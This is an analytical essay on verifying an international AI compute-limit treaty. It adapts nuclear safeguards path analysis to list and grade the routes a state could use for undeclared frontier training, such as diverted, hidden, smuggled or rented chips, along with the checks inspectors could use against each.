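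Under a compute limit, every route needs accelerators, electricity and time, but the rule still has to define what counts towards the limit. Suppose the limit is 10^25 operations. A developer trains a large model with 8 × 10^24 operations, then uses its answers to train a smaller model with another 4 × 10^24, a technique called distillation. Each run is below the limit, so a rule that counts runs separately would allow both. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), would count both towards the smaller model, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the limit. Under his rule, analysts would have to list distillation as a route, and inspectors would have to find out where training data came from.

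If the end point is an ability, such as giving expert help with biological weapons, a state could reach it with less computing by finding better algorithms. The list would then have to include research, which is hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers worked out around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight data-centre chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such small clusters. Inspectors would also have to test models for the forbidden ability, and the science of such tests is still young.

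If the end point is possessing a model, a state does not have to train one. It could steal a model, buy one or get a copy from an ally. The nearest nuclear parallel is the path on which a state secretly imports finished weapons material, but a model is much easier to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable hard drive.

A possession rule could also apply to people who had done nothing secret. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and anyone can download either model. Their draft agreement limits further training of existing models to 10^23 operations instead of banning possession.

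| End point | Routes on the list | Routes left off |
|---|---|---|
| Run above a compute limit | Hidden clusters; undeclared runs on declared chips | Stolen models; small runs with better algorithms |
| Training a model with certain abilities | Any run that produces one, large or small; secret research; extra training of a declared model | Stolen models; large runs that produce weak models |
| Possession of such a model | All of the routes in the row above, plus theft, purchase and copying | Large runs that produce weak models |

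The compute limit gives the shortest list and is the only one of the three that ties every route to a large amount of hardware. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is physical. The imagined agreement on declaring large runs therefore uses a compute limit. So does a similar US–China agreement outlined in a War on the Rocks article, but it counts only computation on "covered chips", so a state could train a model on other chips without breaking it.

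Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call compute used in the main phase of training "a highly imperfect proxy for risk". Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as large training runs. An analyst working for the agreement they propose would need two lists, one of routes to a large run and one of routes to forbidden research.

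### A significant quantity of computing

The limit itself could serve as the significant quantity, but experts disagree widely about where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or ways to verify them. Four would ban training above a set level, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Thresholds for runs allowed under a licence or with monitoring start between 10^22 and 10^25 operations.

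How much hardware a state would need depends on which figure the agreement adopts. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre accelerator from 2022, can do 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, it does about 3.4 × 10^19 a day, so 10^25 operations take about 293,000 chip-days. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need if they all run at 40%.

| Limit (operations) | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
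|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 293 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 | 80 years | 8 years | 293 days |

An inspector who finds 8 kilograms of undeclared plutonium knows it is a significant quantity, but one who finds 1,000 undeclared H100s doesn't yet know whether anyone has broken a limit of 10^25 operations, because that depends on how long the chips have been running. The equivalent of missing plutonium is therefore chip time that is unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps records of what its chips have done and verifiers check them. The operator then shows that any chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

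A declared data centre with 20,000 H100s would have 1.8 million chip-days in a 90-day quarter. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 operations in that quarter, verifiers would have to account for about 84% of those chip-days, and for a limit of 10^24, more than 98%. Even if they accounted for 95% every quarter, the missing 5% would add up to a run of 10^25 before the end of the fourth quarter.

Allen and colleagues separate the strategically significant quantity, 10^25 operations, from the quantity inspectors try to detect, which has to be much smaller because a state can collect its chip time from several places. Baker and colleagues note that a violator will normally choose the kind of cheating inspectors are least likely to detect, but could also mix small amounts of several kinds. If inspectors ignored discrepancies of up to 500 chips at each site, a state with 20 sites could gather 10,000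 chips.

Scher and colleagues set the detection quantity very low. Their agreement would ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at 40% would need five years to reach the agreement's limit of 10^24 operations for training new models, which is probably too slow to be worth trying. But they would reach the 10^23 limit for further training of existing models in about six months. The rule on cluster size therefore does much more to enforce the limit on new models than the limit on further training.

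### A quantity that shrinks

The IAEA can use the same figure for decades for how much plutonium a bomb needs, because that depends mostly on physics. But the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year as developers find better training methods. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that it falls by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later.

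Algorithmic progress lets a state train a model as capable as one that takes 10^25 operations today without reaching the limit. It doesn't shorten the time needed to reach 10^25 operations. The table starts with 10,000 H100s running for 29 days and shows how many could later train an equally capable model in the same time. The faster rate of progress is an assumption, included because Scher and Thiergart expect that AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress.

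| Years from now | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,333 | 1,667 |
| 2 | 1,111 | 278 |
| 3 | 370 | 46 |

Fewer than 16 chips would be enough in year four at the sixfold rate, or in year six at the threefold rate, and Scher and colleagues' rule would let them run unmonitored.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the threefold rate. A verifier would have little warning of a similar jump, especially if the people who found the new method kept it secret.

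The agreement could lower the limit as methods improve. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body can change it immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless an executive council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. A temporary change could deal with an emergency, but either government could still block the lasting changes needed to keep up with better methods.

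Baker and colleagues instead define large-scale computing as thousands of chips running for several months, which they intend to keep pace with the most advanced developers. The threshold, measured in total computation, therefore rises as chips improve. This suits governments that mainly worry about a rival getting ahead, since whoever uses the most computing will probably still have the best models. It is less suitable for governments that fear one particular ability, because each year more countries could reach that ability with a training run too small to count.

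Lowering the agreement's limit also changes the list of routes. If the limit falls by a factor of three, a cluster that needed 293 days to exceed it needs 98, even if the state has bought no new chips. The IAEA updates a state's paths when it learns something new about that state. An AI verifier would also have to update every state's routes whenever someone published a better way to train models.

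### How quickly inspectors would have to notice

At Ispra, the problem of speed came from existing but unloaded weapons. Accelerators pose a similar problem because the United States and China have clusters that answer customers' questions and could switch to training at short notice. With 100,000 H100s, a government could exceed a limit of 10^25 FLOP in three days, so an inspector who visits once a month would probably arrive too late.

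Scher and colleagues accept that a state could break out much faster under their plan than if governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them. After dismantlement, a state might need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. Their plan keeps the chips so that people can go on using current AI, and it relies on inspectors with continuous access to the chips and on governments willing to act.

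The IAEA's timeliness goals depend on how much work a state would still have to do on its material. Nobody seems to have proposed a similar scale for accelerators, but the arithmetic suggests a rough one. Chips connected in a large cluster would need continuous monitoring or checks every few days. For chips in storage or scattered over many small sites, the deadline for detection could be weeks or months, because the state would have to install and connect them first. For chips only on order, it could be a year.

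These deadlines would have to be strict, because inspectors lose most of their influence when the run ends. A state with enough plutonium metal still has to make a bomb, which gives other governments time to put pressure on it, but a state with a newly trained model can copy it to another site the same day. Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, which gives inspectors some extra time, but the state can do that work wherever it has taken the copy.

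### Permitted work as cover

Allen and colleagues set the detection probability of a permitted activity to zero, because inspectors do not need to monitor something the treaty allows. They also warn that permitted activity can mask cheating. Under a warhead treaty, inspectors might be able to leave permitted activity unmonitored and still detect cheating by watching the places where the state loads its weapons. In a data centre, the permitted work and the violation can take place on the same chips, so inspectors who ignored inference because it was legal would be ignoring most of the activity that could hide prohibited training.

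Which routes are worth taking also depends on what the agreement permits. Allen and colleagues note that a state with a military fuel cycle outside safeguards has no reason to misuse its civil plants, because the military route is legal and easier. An AI agreement that exempted military data centres would have the same effect. A government could train any model it liked in an exempt building, so there would be nothing for inspectors to find elsewhere. Harack and colleagues assume that a future treaty may have to cover even very sensitive military and intelligence computing. Governments would find that difficult to accept.

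### Chips compared with fissile material

AI chips are easier to count than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium often pass through a plant as liquid or powder, and some sticks to the pipes, so inspectors never get an exact figure. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so a shortfall can't be explained by imprecise measurement. But nobody has counted them all. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the world's total at about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers could link 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could reduce the remainder to about a million.

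Smuggling makes it harder to establish how many chips each country has. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. (An H100-equivalent is as much computing power as one H100.) The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power. Even 1% of the smuggled computing power would reach 10^25 operations in about six weeks. A chip register would therefore start with a gap many times larger than the quantity it was supposed to detect. The IAEA had a similar problem in North Korea, where it had to start from an opening declaration it could not take on trust.

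Inspectors would also need to define which chips count as AI chips, since no sharp line separates them from other chips in the way that plutonium is distinct from other elements. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming chips out of their analysis, while Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer might one day combine many of them for training. If that became practical, analysts would have to add routes that start with buying gaming chips in ordinary shops.

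Fissile material lasts far longer than chips. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a bomb's worth that a state hid in 1990 would still be enough for a bomb. Chips eventually fail, and newer ones do the same work on less electricity. Chips that the first count missed will therefore matter less with time, which partly eases the problem of starting a register late. Until they fail, however, better algorithms make them more useful. A hidden store of 1,000 H100s that would need 293 days to match a 10^25 FLOP training run with today's algorithms would need about 11 days if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year for three years.

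Inspectors can use radiation to help find nuclear material, and a few particles can reveal past work, as they did at Natanz. A chip that is switched off gives no such signal, and a data centre need not leave any physical trace of a finished run, so inspectors would have to rely on heat and electricity use while the chips were running. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers that look out of place on a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 looks like a hotel's or a hospital's, and everything for 100 fits in a 12-metre container. They conclude that satellites can find most sites with more than 10,000 that nobody is trying to hide, although this rests on one open-source study. If the state is hiding its sites, they can't rule out a secret cluster of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

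Nuclear material and AI accelerators both have lawful uses, but accelerators are more widely spread. Many countries have nuclear reactors, yet most nuclear material stays in a limited number of specialised places. Companies, universities and governments all run AI accelerators, often on private data. A state could hide training at any of these organisations, so an acquisition path analysis for AI would have to list many more routes.

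Copying has no nuclear equivalent. Inspectors who find stolen plutonium can take it away and know that the state has that much less, but if they find an illegal model, they can delete that copy and still not be able to prove that no others exist. Scher and colleagues think one superintelligent system anywhere would be a catastrophe, so they want an agreement that never fails, while the IAEA promises only credible assurance. Readers who think that danger is less likely may accept a lower standard, which would let a verifier set lower coverage goals for the harder routes.

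Some differences make listing routes easier. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips or the specialised memory and machines they depend on. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a secret factory for them is not feasible today and probably won't be in the next few years. For now, an analyst could leave secret production off the list, whereas the IAEA always has to consider secret enrichment. Chips also arrive ready to use, so the state does not have to convert, enrich or reprocess anything. Each route therefore has fewer steps, which also gives inspectors fewer chances to detect it.

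### The nearest published work

Several publications contain parts of a path analysis for AI training, and Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to a complete one. They divide an AI verifier's work into preventing prohibited use of monitored chips, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They sort the measures in the eight proposals under these tasks and ask how small a cluster must be before each measure stops working. As the cluster size limit falls, finding hidden chips fails first, and the proposals give it less attention than monitoring known sites.

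Koopmanschap and Barten's headings describe what the verifier has to do, whereas a path analysis follows the steps a state would take. They include no such sequences, do not compare countries, and leave out how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

Baker and colleagues borrowed more directly from the IAEA, starting from one of its frameworks to separate declared from undeclared computing. They then changed the framework so that a state that passed every check could not logically have broken the rules. This protects against missing a whole category of cheating, but it does not show which steps a violator would take within each category.

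Other researchers have studied single pieces in more depth. Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify a ban on AI research, from whistleblowers to sting operations. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed with hiding them in a mine or an ordinary industrial building, much as an IAEA analyst would compare alternative edges between the same two nodes. To turn these pieces into a list of routes, someone has to put them in the order a state would use them.

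## The routes to undeclared frontier training

The Livermore researchers sorted nuclear cheating into diversion, misuse, clandestine production and undeclared import, and the same four categories cover undeclared AI training. A state could divert declared accelerators to an undeclared site, or misuse a declared data centre by secretly training a model there. It could also train a model at a hidden site on undeclared chips, or import chips, computing power or a finished model without declaring them. Nobody has published a list of these routes, though studies of smuggling, data centres and verification describe most of the steps.

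The imagined agreement first needs a chip register, a verified list of the accelerators a state holds and where they are, because inspectors can't call a chip "declared" without one. The limit stays at 10^25 operations, which 10,000 H100s could exceed in 29 days.

Training a model above the limit is much easier than matching the best models. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* assumes that a frontier run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents and 150 to 200 megawatts of power. A government that only wants to exceed the limit could do so with a tenth of the chips, and some routes are practical only at that smaller scale.

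### Moving declared chips

To divert accelerators, a state would:

1. prepare a building with enough electricity and cooling;
2. take the chips out of a declared data centre;
3. install them at the new site and connect them into a cluster;
4. bring in the training code, data and technicians;
5. keep the cluster running for weeks and store the finished model.

A state with an AI industry already has everything on this list except the building, which probably takes the longest to acquire. To hold 10,000 H100s, the building needs about 15 megawatts for the servers and network switches, and room for about 1,250 eight-chip servers.

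The clearest sign is a shortfall of chips at the declared site. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is accused of having one. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI puts the difference at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, which could pass the limit in under three days. Nobody has publicly established where those chips are. Some could be in storage or in transit, much as a gap in a nuclear material balance can have an innocent cause. Inspectors can also use the size of a shortfall to estimate how soon the state could pass the limit.

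### Training secretly in a declared data centre

Misuse of a declared cluster has the fewest steps. The operators set aside part of the cluster, load the code and data, train while reporting other work, and copy the finished weights elsewhere. The state has already paid for the chips, power and network, and the staff do this kind of work every day, so the only added cost is what customers would have paid for the same chip time.

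Outside observers learn little because nothing changes outside the building. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, uses satellite images, cooling equipment and regulatory filings to estimate that the Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts for computing. A site of that size could pass the limit in a day and a half. But Epoch AI labels its guess that Google DeepMind uses the chips "speculative". 404 Media quotes Epoch AI as saying that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may leave it "in the dark about who uses it".

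The signs of undeclared training are inside the building. They include chip time that the operator can't account for and heavy traffic between groups of chips, which training requires but answering questions in text does not. Scher and Thiergart think limits on this traffic are an especially promising way to tell the two apart. They are less hopeful about power readings, which would be hard to interpret if the state was trying to mislead inspectors. Inspectors could also learn from the technicians, some of whom would know what the cluster was doing.

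### A hidden site with chips that nobody declared

The hidden site corresponds to Natanz in the nuclear case. The steps are the same as for diversion, except that the state never registers the chips, so no declared site shows a shortfall.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins, because no more can reach hidden sites later. A state that planned to cheat would then have to set chips aside before its opening declaration.

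Chips that a country makes itself might be the hardest part of that declaration to check. According to the United Nations (2025), a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and foreign suppliers keep records of whom they sold to. If China makes a chip and uses it at home, the records are all in China. China's output is small so far. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. It also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few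 years. Training on Chinese chips would still be possible, but slower and more expensive.

A hidden cluster also needs people on site. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a hidden run on 10,000 H100s would stop about 140 times in 29 days. Technicians fix many of these faults by hand, for example by reseating a cable or cleaning an optical connector.

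The IAEA's Physical Model rates indicators by how specific they are to one process, and Reed and Feldman would also ask how necessary each one is. For a hidden site of 10,000 H100s, the ratings might be:

| Sign | Specific to AI computing? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| About 15 megawatts of electricity | Weak, since many factories use as much | Yes |
| Cooling equipment too large for the building | Medium | Yes, in some form |
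| Thousands of high-speed network links | Strong | Yes, for a single large cluster |
| Server imports with no matching records | Medium | No, if the chips are already in the country |
| Hiring of data-centre technicians | Weak | No, if the state already employs enough |

Every hidden site needs electricity, but heavy electricity use is only a weak sign of AI computing. A new 15-megawatt customer gives an electricity company no reason to suspect AI. The site deserves a closer look when it also has unusual cooling and has received network switches.

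Public researchers can find large data centres that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI says their cooling equipment makes them discoverable. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers start from news and satellite images, then use permits and company disclosures to estimate a site's capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the sites Epoch AI had identified housed 15% of the world's advanced AI chips. This share is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and a verifier with inspectors and company records would find more.

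But Epoch AI told 404 Media that it could miss many data centres under 100 megawatts, which together might hold a lot of AI computing power. At 1.5 kilowatts per H100, including servers and switches, a 100-megawatt site holds about 67,000 H100s and could pass the limit in less than five days.

### Chips, computing and models from abroad

Chip smuggling into China is the best-documented part of any route. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, a 2023 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described paths smugglers could take and estimated how many chips each might carry. It is the nearest thing to an early list of routes, although it covers only getting the chips.

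Much more evidence has appeared since then. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites independent reports that smugglers moved tens to hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024 (CNAS (2025)). In one case, a broker handled a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s. American prosecutors have since charged several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment through a front company. In the indictment, they explicitly state only that $510 million worth reached China.

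Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 combines two methods. One starts from allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, adjusts for false claims and undiscovered cases, and gives about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each is likely to sell, and gives about 700,000. Their rough agreement is encouraging, but the first method assumes that investigators find about a quarter of the smuggling, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI thinks the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

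Smugglers have left several kinds of trace:

- **Customs records that disagree:** China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.
- **Purchase records:** C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026.
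- **Suppliers' checks:** the order for 2,400 H100s was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia's staff.

Tracing can detect a group as small as these 56 chips, which would need 14 years to pass the limit even if each were as fast as an H100.

The evidence is also biased toward chips smuggled for resale. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and talk to journalists. Epoch AI notes that reporters have more trouble seeing schemes that buyers run for themselves. A government hiding chips from a verifier would be that kind of buyer, so its imports might leave fewer traces than the smuggling known today.

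However, smugglers have hidden these chips from the American government, which doesn't mean they are hidden inside China. Quartz reported that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted chips in about three dozen data centres in the western deserts. Anyone with access to those buildings could count the chips. If China joined an agreement, its smuggled chips could supply a covert run only if China left them off the register.

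A state can also rent computing from a cloud company abroad. It uploads its code and data, trains the model, and downloads the weights. Epoch AI notes that American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to use chips outside China, subject to sanctions lists and limits on use. The imagined agreement covers a state's training runs wherever the chips are, so an undeclared run in a rented data centre would break it. The evidence would be the provider's customer records, the payments, and one customer's use of thousands of connected chips for weeks.

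How well inspectors could follow this up depends on whether the host country has signed the agreement. A signatory's data centres are on its own register, but inspectors have no right to enter a country that hasn't signed. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States, about 10% to China and about 18% to all other countries combined. On a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, that 18% would be about 3.6 million, so even a minor cloud market outside the agreement could have enough for a training run.

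Stealing or buying a finished model is not a route under a compute limit, but it still matters because a small training run on someone else's model can produce a powerful one. The Chinese military seems to use foreign work openly in this way. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* analysed thousands of the military's published procurement documents and found it buying models that developers had trained on American chips or distilled from American models. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, notes that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported attempts to distil their models against their terms of service. The companies noticed signs of these attempts in how customers were using their systems.

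### Combinations, and work spread over many sites

The four kinds of action combine into routes, as they do on nuclear paths. Suppose a state can take chips from declared data centres, leave existing chips off the register, or import them. It can then put the chips in one hidden site or in many small ones, which makes six routes. Undeclared runs in a declared data centre or on rented computing add two more, for a total of eight. A secret chip factory would add another two, but most analysts would leave it out for now.

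A state can also split training by type of work. In the later part of training, a declared data centre could generate the answers that the model learns from while a smaller hidden cluster updates the weights. Generating the answers would look like ordinary inference, but a large volume of output that no customer ordered could be a sign of covert training.

The hardest combination to assess is training spread over distant sites. In a normal run, the chips exchange updates after every step. For a model with 72 billion weights stored at four bytes each, one full update is 288 gigabytes. Over an ordinary internet link, the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data.

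Researchers have reduced communication between sites by having each site train its own copy of the model for a while, then send the others a compressed summary of what changed. Covenant-72B, one of the largest public models trained this way, has 72 billion weights. Its developers compressed each update by a factor of about 146, to roughly 2 gigabytes, and sent updates only once every 30 steps.

This is still far from a frontier run. Covenant-72B used about 20 copies, while a frontier cluster divided in the same way might need thousands. Nobody seems to have compared it with an identical model trained normally, so it's unclear how much the method reduces quality. By the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token (a fragment of a word), a model of that size would have to train on about 23 trillion tokens to pass the limit.

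Experts disagree about how much distributed training matters. Scher and Thiergart think a state breaking an agreement might well train in a highly distributed way, and that several groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. They therefore think verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centres and should track chips more than buildings. More sceptical analysts point out that published experiments are small and that it is unknown how much distribution would slow training at frontier scale.

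Dividing a cluster makes each site harder to notice, but it also gives inspectors more sites to find. Suppose a state puts 500 H100s in each of 20 places. If inspectors have a 5% chance of finding each site, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one. If they have a 1% chance of finding each site, their chance of finding at least one drops to 18%. Both figures assume that finding one site doesn't affect the chance of finding another. In practice the sites share staff, suppliers and data links, so finding one would probably help inspectors find the others.

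### How much computing would escape

The best-known estimate comes from Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI chips. In a supplement on covert projects, the group estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence.

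The 0.1% figure used in some commentary on the plan is the bottom of an 80% interval that assumes the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, says instead that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5%. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare.

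The table applies these shares to the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates companies had sold by the end of 2025. The last column shows the worst case, in which one state holds all the missing chips and runs them as a single cluster.

| Estimate | Share of world total | H100-equivalents | Time to pass 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, low end | 0.1% | 20,000 | 15 days |
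| Outside large data centres (Rodriguez and Cox) | 1% | 200,000 | 35 hours |
| Plan A, high end | 1.4% | 280,000 | 25 hours |
| Not tracked down (Astral Codex Ten) | 1.5% | 300,000 | 23 hours |

Even the most optimistic share of hidden chips is far too large for this agreement. Hidden chips would need at least a year to pass 10^25 operations only if there were no more than about 800 of them, or 0.004% of the world total. A limit of 10^27 would allow 80,000, or 0.4%, which is inside Plan A's range. Under an agreement with a low limit, inspectors couldn't rely on counting chips alone and would also have to find sites or people.

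Plan A can accept a larger share because it aims instead to keep any covert project far behind the monitored ones, which go on training much larger models. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and one version gives the covert project 500,000. Astral Codex Ten reports that the forecasters estimate such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This estimate depends on the covert project not learning the better training methods that others discover, and the forecasters say they remain very uncertain about covert projects.

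World totals also don't show differences between countries. If inspectors fail to account for 1% of the chips in China and in the United States, they miss about 20,000 H100-equivalents in China and about 144,000 in the United States, and the American chips would be enough to pass the limit in two days. An error rate that the United States would accept for China's chips might therefore be too high for China to accept for American chips.

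### Which routes are easiest

Here are invented grades for each route on the Jülich scale, from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive), for a state with a large AI industry that wants a run just above 10^25 operations:

| Route | Difficulty | Time | Cost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared run in a declared data centre | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Undeclared run on computing rented abroad | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
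| One hidden site, chips already in the country | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Many small sites, chips already in the country | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| One hidden site, smuggled chips | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.33 |
| One hidden site, chips from a secret factory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |

The declared data centre ranks first because everything is in place. Renting chips is nearly as easy, and the run's roughly 7 million chip-hours would cost $21 million at an assumed $3 each. Buying 10,000 H100s at the price in the smuggling case above would cost about $500 million. A hidden site needs a suitable building, and Plan A's forecast gives its covert project a year's head start. Training across many small sites gets the worst grade for difficulty because nobody has shown that it works at this scale.

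The order changes for a state with few chips of its own. It has no large data centre to misuse and no stock to hide, so renting ranks first and smuggling second. The gap between the first row and the rest widens for a state that wants to match the best models, because a hidden site would need 150 megawatts and far more technicians.

These grades leave out secrecy, which is the main reason to build a hidden site. In the Jülich model, if a state would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding on its easiest route, inspectors need a 50% chance of detecting a run in the declared data centre but only a 20% chance at the hidden site. The 20% may still be harder to reach. The IAEA could watch declared plants closely, but it had no working measure against five of the six known hidden programmes.

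Researchers disagree about the main danger. Koopmanschap and Barten worry most about hidden chips. Rodriguez and Cox report the view that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with monitored projects. Both positions can hold if a hidden project could easily exceed a limit on training but couldn't overtake the monitored projects. Which route deserves the most attention would then depend on whether governments are more afraid of a single dangerous model or of a rival taking the lead.

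### Routes that nobody has listed

A critic could say that any such list will miss something, which is a strong objection to any claim that the list is complete. An analyst in the 1980s would probably have left out Iraq's electromagnetic separation, and AI changes faster than uranium enrichment did.

A list of broad categories is less likely to miss a route than a list of specific methods, because under a compute limit some hardware has to do the operations. That hardware is either on a register or not, and it is in a declared place, a hidden one or another country. A state can still find new ways to act within a category, and the categories depend on definitions. If gaming chips or a new kind of processor became good enough for training, a state could do a large run without using anything the agreement counts as an accelerator. Better algorithms could also let a state get the model it wants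 without passing the limit.

Analysts can assess newly proposed routes, such as underwater data centres, the same way as the others. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* finds that power and cooling would be manageable, but that technicians can't repair chips in a sealed capsule on the seabed without bringing it up. The capsule Microsoft tested off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 used 240 kilowatts, so a 150-megawatt run would need more than 600 capsules of that size.

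Building underwater data centers would also leave signs. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes similar skills, and their shipyards are visible from space. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables, and these ships broadcast their positions. The paper concludes that a state is more likely to choose an underground site or a disguised building on land, although the risk isn't zero. An analyst could put this route near the bottom of the list and devote very few resources to it.

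The list could include an entry called "unlisted route" for routes that nobody has thought of. This entry would justify spending some of the budget on sources of information that don't depend on a particular route, such as staff who report what they have seen. It would also remind the verifier that any overall detection probability covers only the routes on the list.

But analysts could not give this entry steps, signs or a performance target, because they don't know what they are looking for. They also can't include it in the Jülich calculation without making up a chance of detection. If they set that chance to zero and give the unlisted route any value to the state, the model predicts that the state will always cheat, however well inspectors cover everything else.

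The entry is more useful as a place to record observations that fit no known route. A country might buy thousands of network switches with no data centre to put them in, or a group of AI researchers might stop publishing at the same time. Each could have an ordinary explanation. If several such observations pointed to the same activity, analysts could work out its steps and list it as a new route.

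## Steps and checks that all the routes share

A verifier would waste effort by giving each route a separate set of checks, because the routes overlap. Comparing the routes shows where one check would cover several of them and where several checks would fail for the same reason.

A shared step is one that a violator has to take on every route. A verifier with a good check on that step would catch violators on all the listed routes, and on any unlisted route that includes it. A shared dependency is something that several checks rely on. For example, inspectors need an accurate chip register to know how many accelerators a data centre should hold and how many are missing. If the register is false, checks that look separate can fail together. A verifier who organises everything around chips may gain a shared step but also a shared dependency, because violators need accelerators and inspectors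 need a list of them.

### Obtaining accelerators

Getting hold of accelerators is the obvious candidate for a shared step, because a compute limit ties every route to hardware.

On two routes, however, the state doesn't have to obtain any chips. If it trains secretly in its own declared data centre, it already holds them lawfully, and if it rents computing abroad, they stay with the cloud company. In the invented grades for a state with a large AI industry, these two routes were the easiest. A verifier who looked only for chip transfers would miss both.

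All the routes involve using accelerators for long enough to train a model. But the state can do this in a declared data centre, at a hidden site or in another country, and the verifier would need a different check in each place.

Nearly all chips also come from a factory, where a verifier could record them as they leave, but it is too late to do this for the millions that companies have already sold.

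Stealing a model does not break a compute limit, so accelerator time remains a step shared by all routes to breaking one. Under a ban on possession, however, theft would be a route without training. The state would need some chips to run the model, but not many. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold it. Scher and colleagues' proposal would allow a group of that size outside monitored facilities.

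The nuclear example of a state with one research reactor had a similar exception. Every path included reprocessing except the one in which the state imported separated plutonium.

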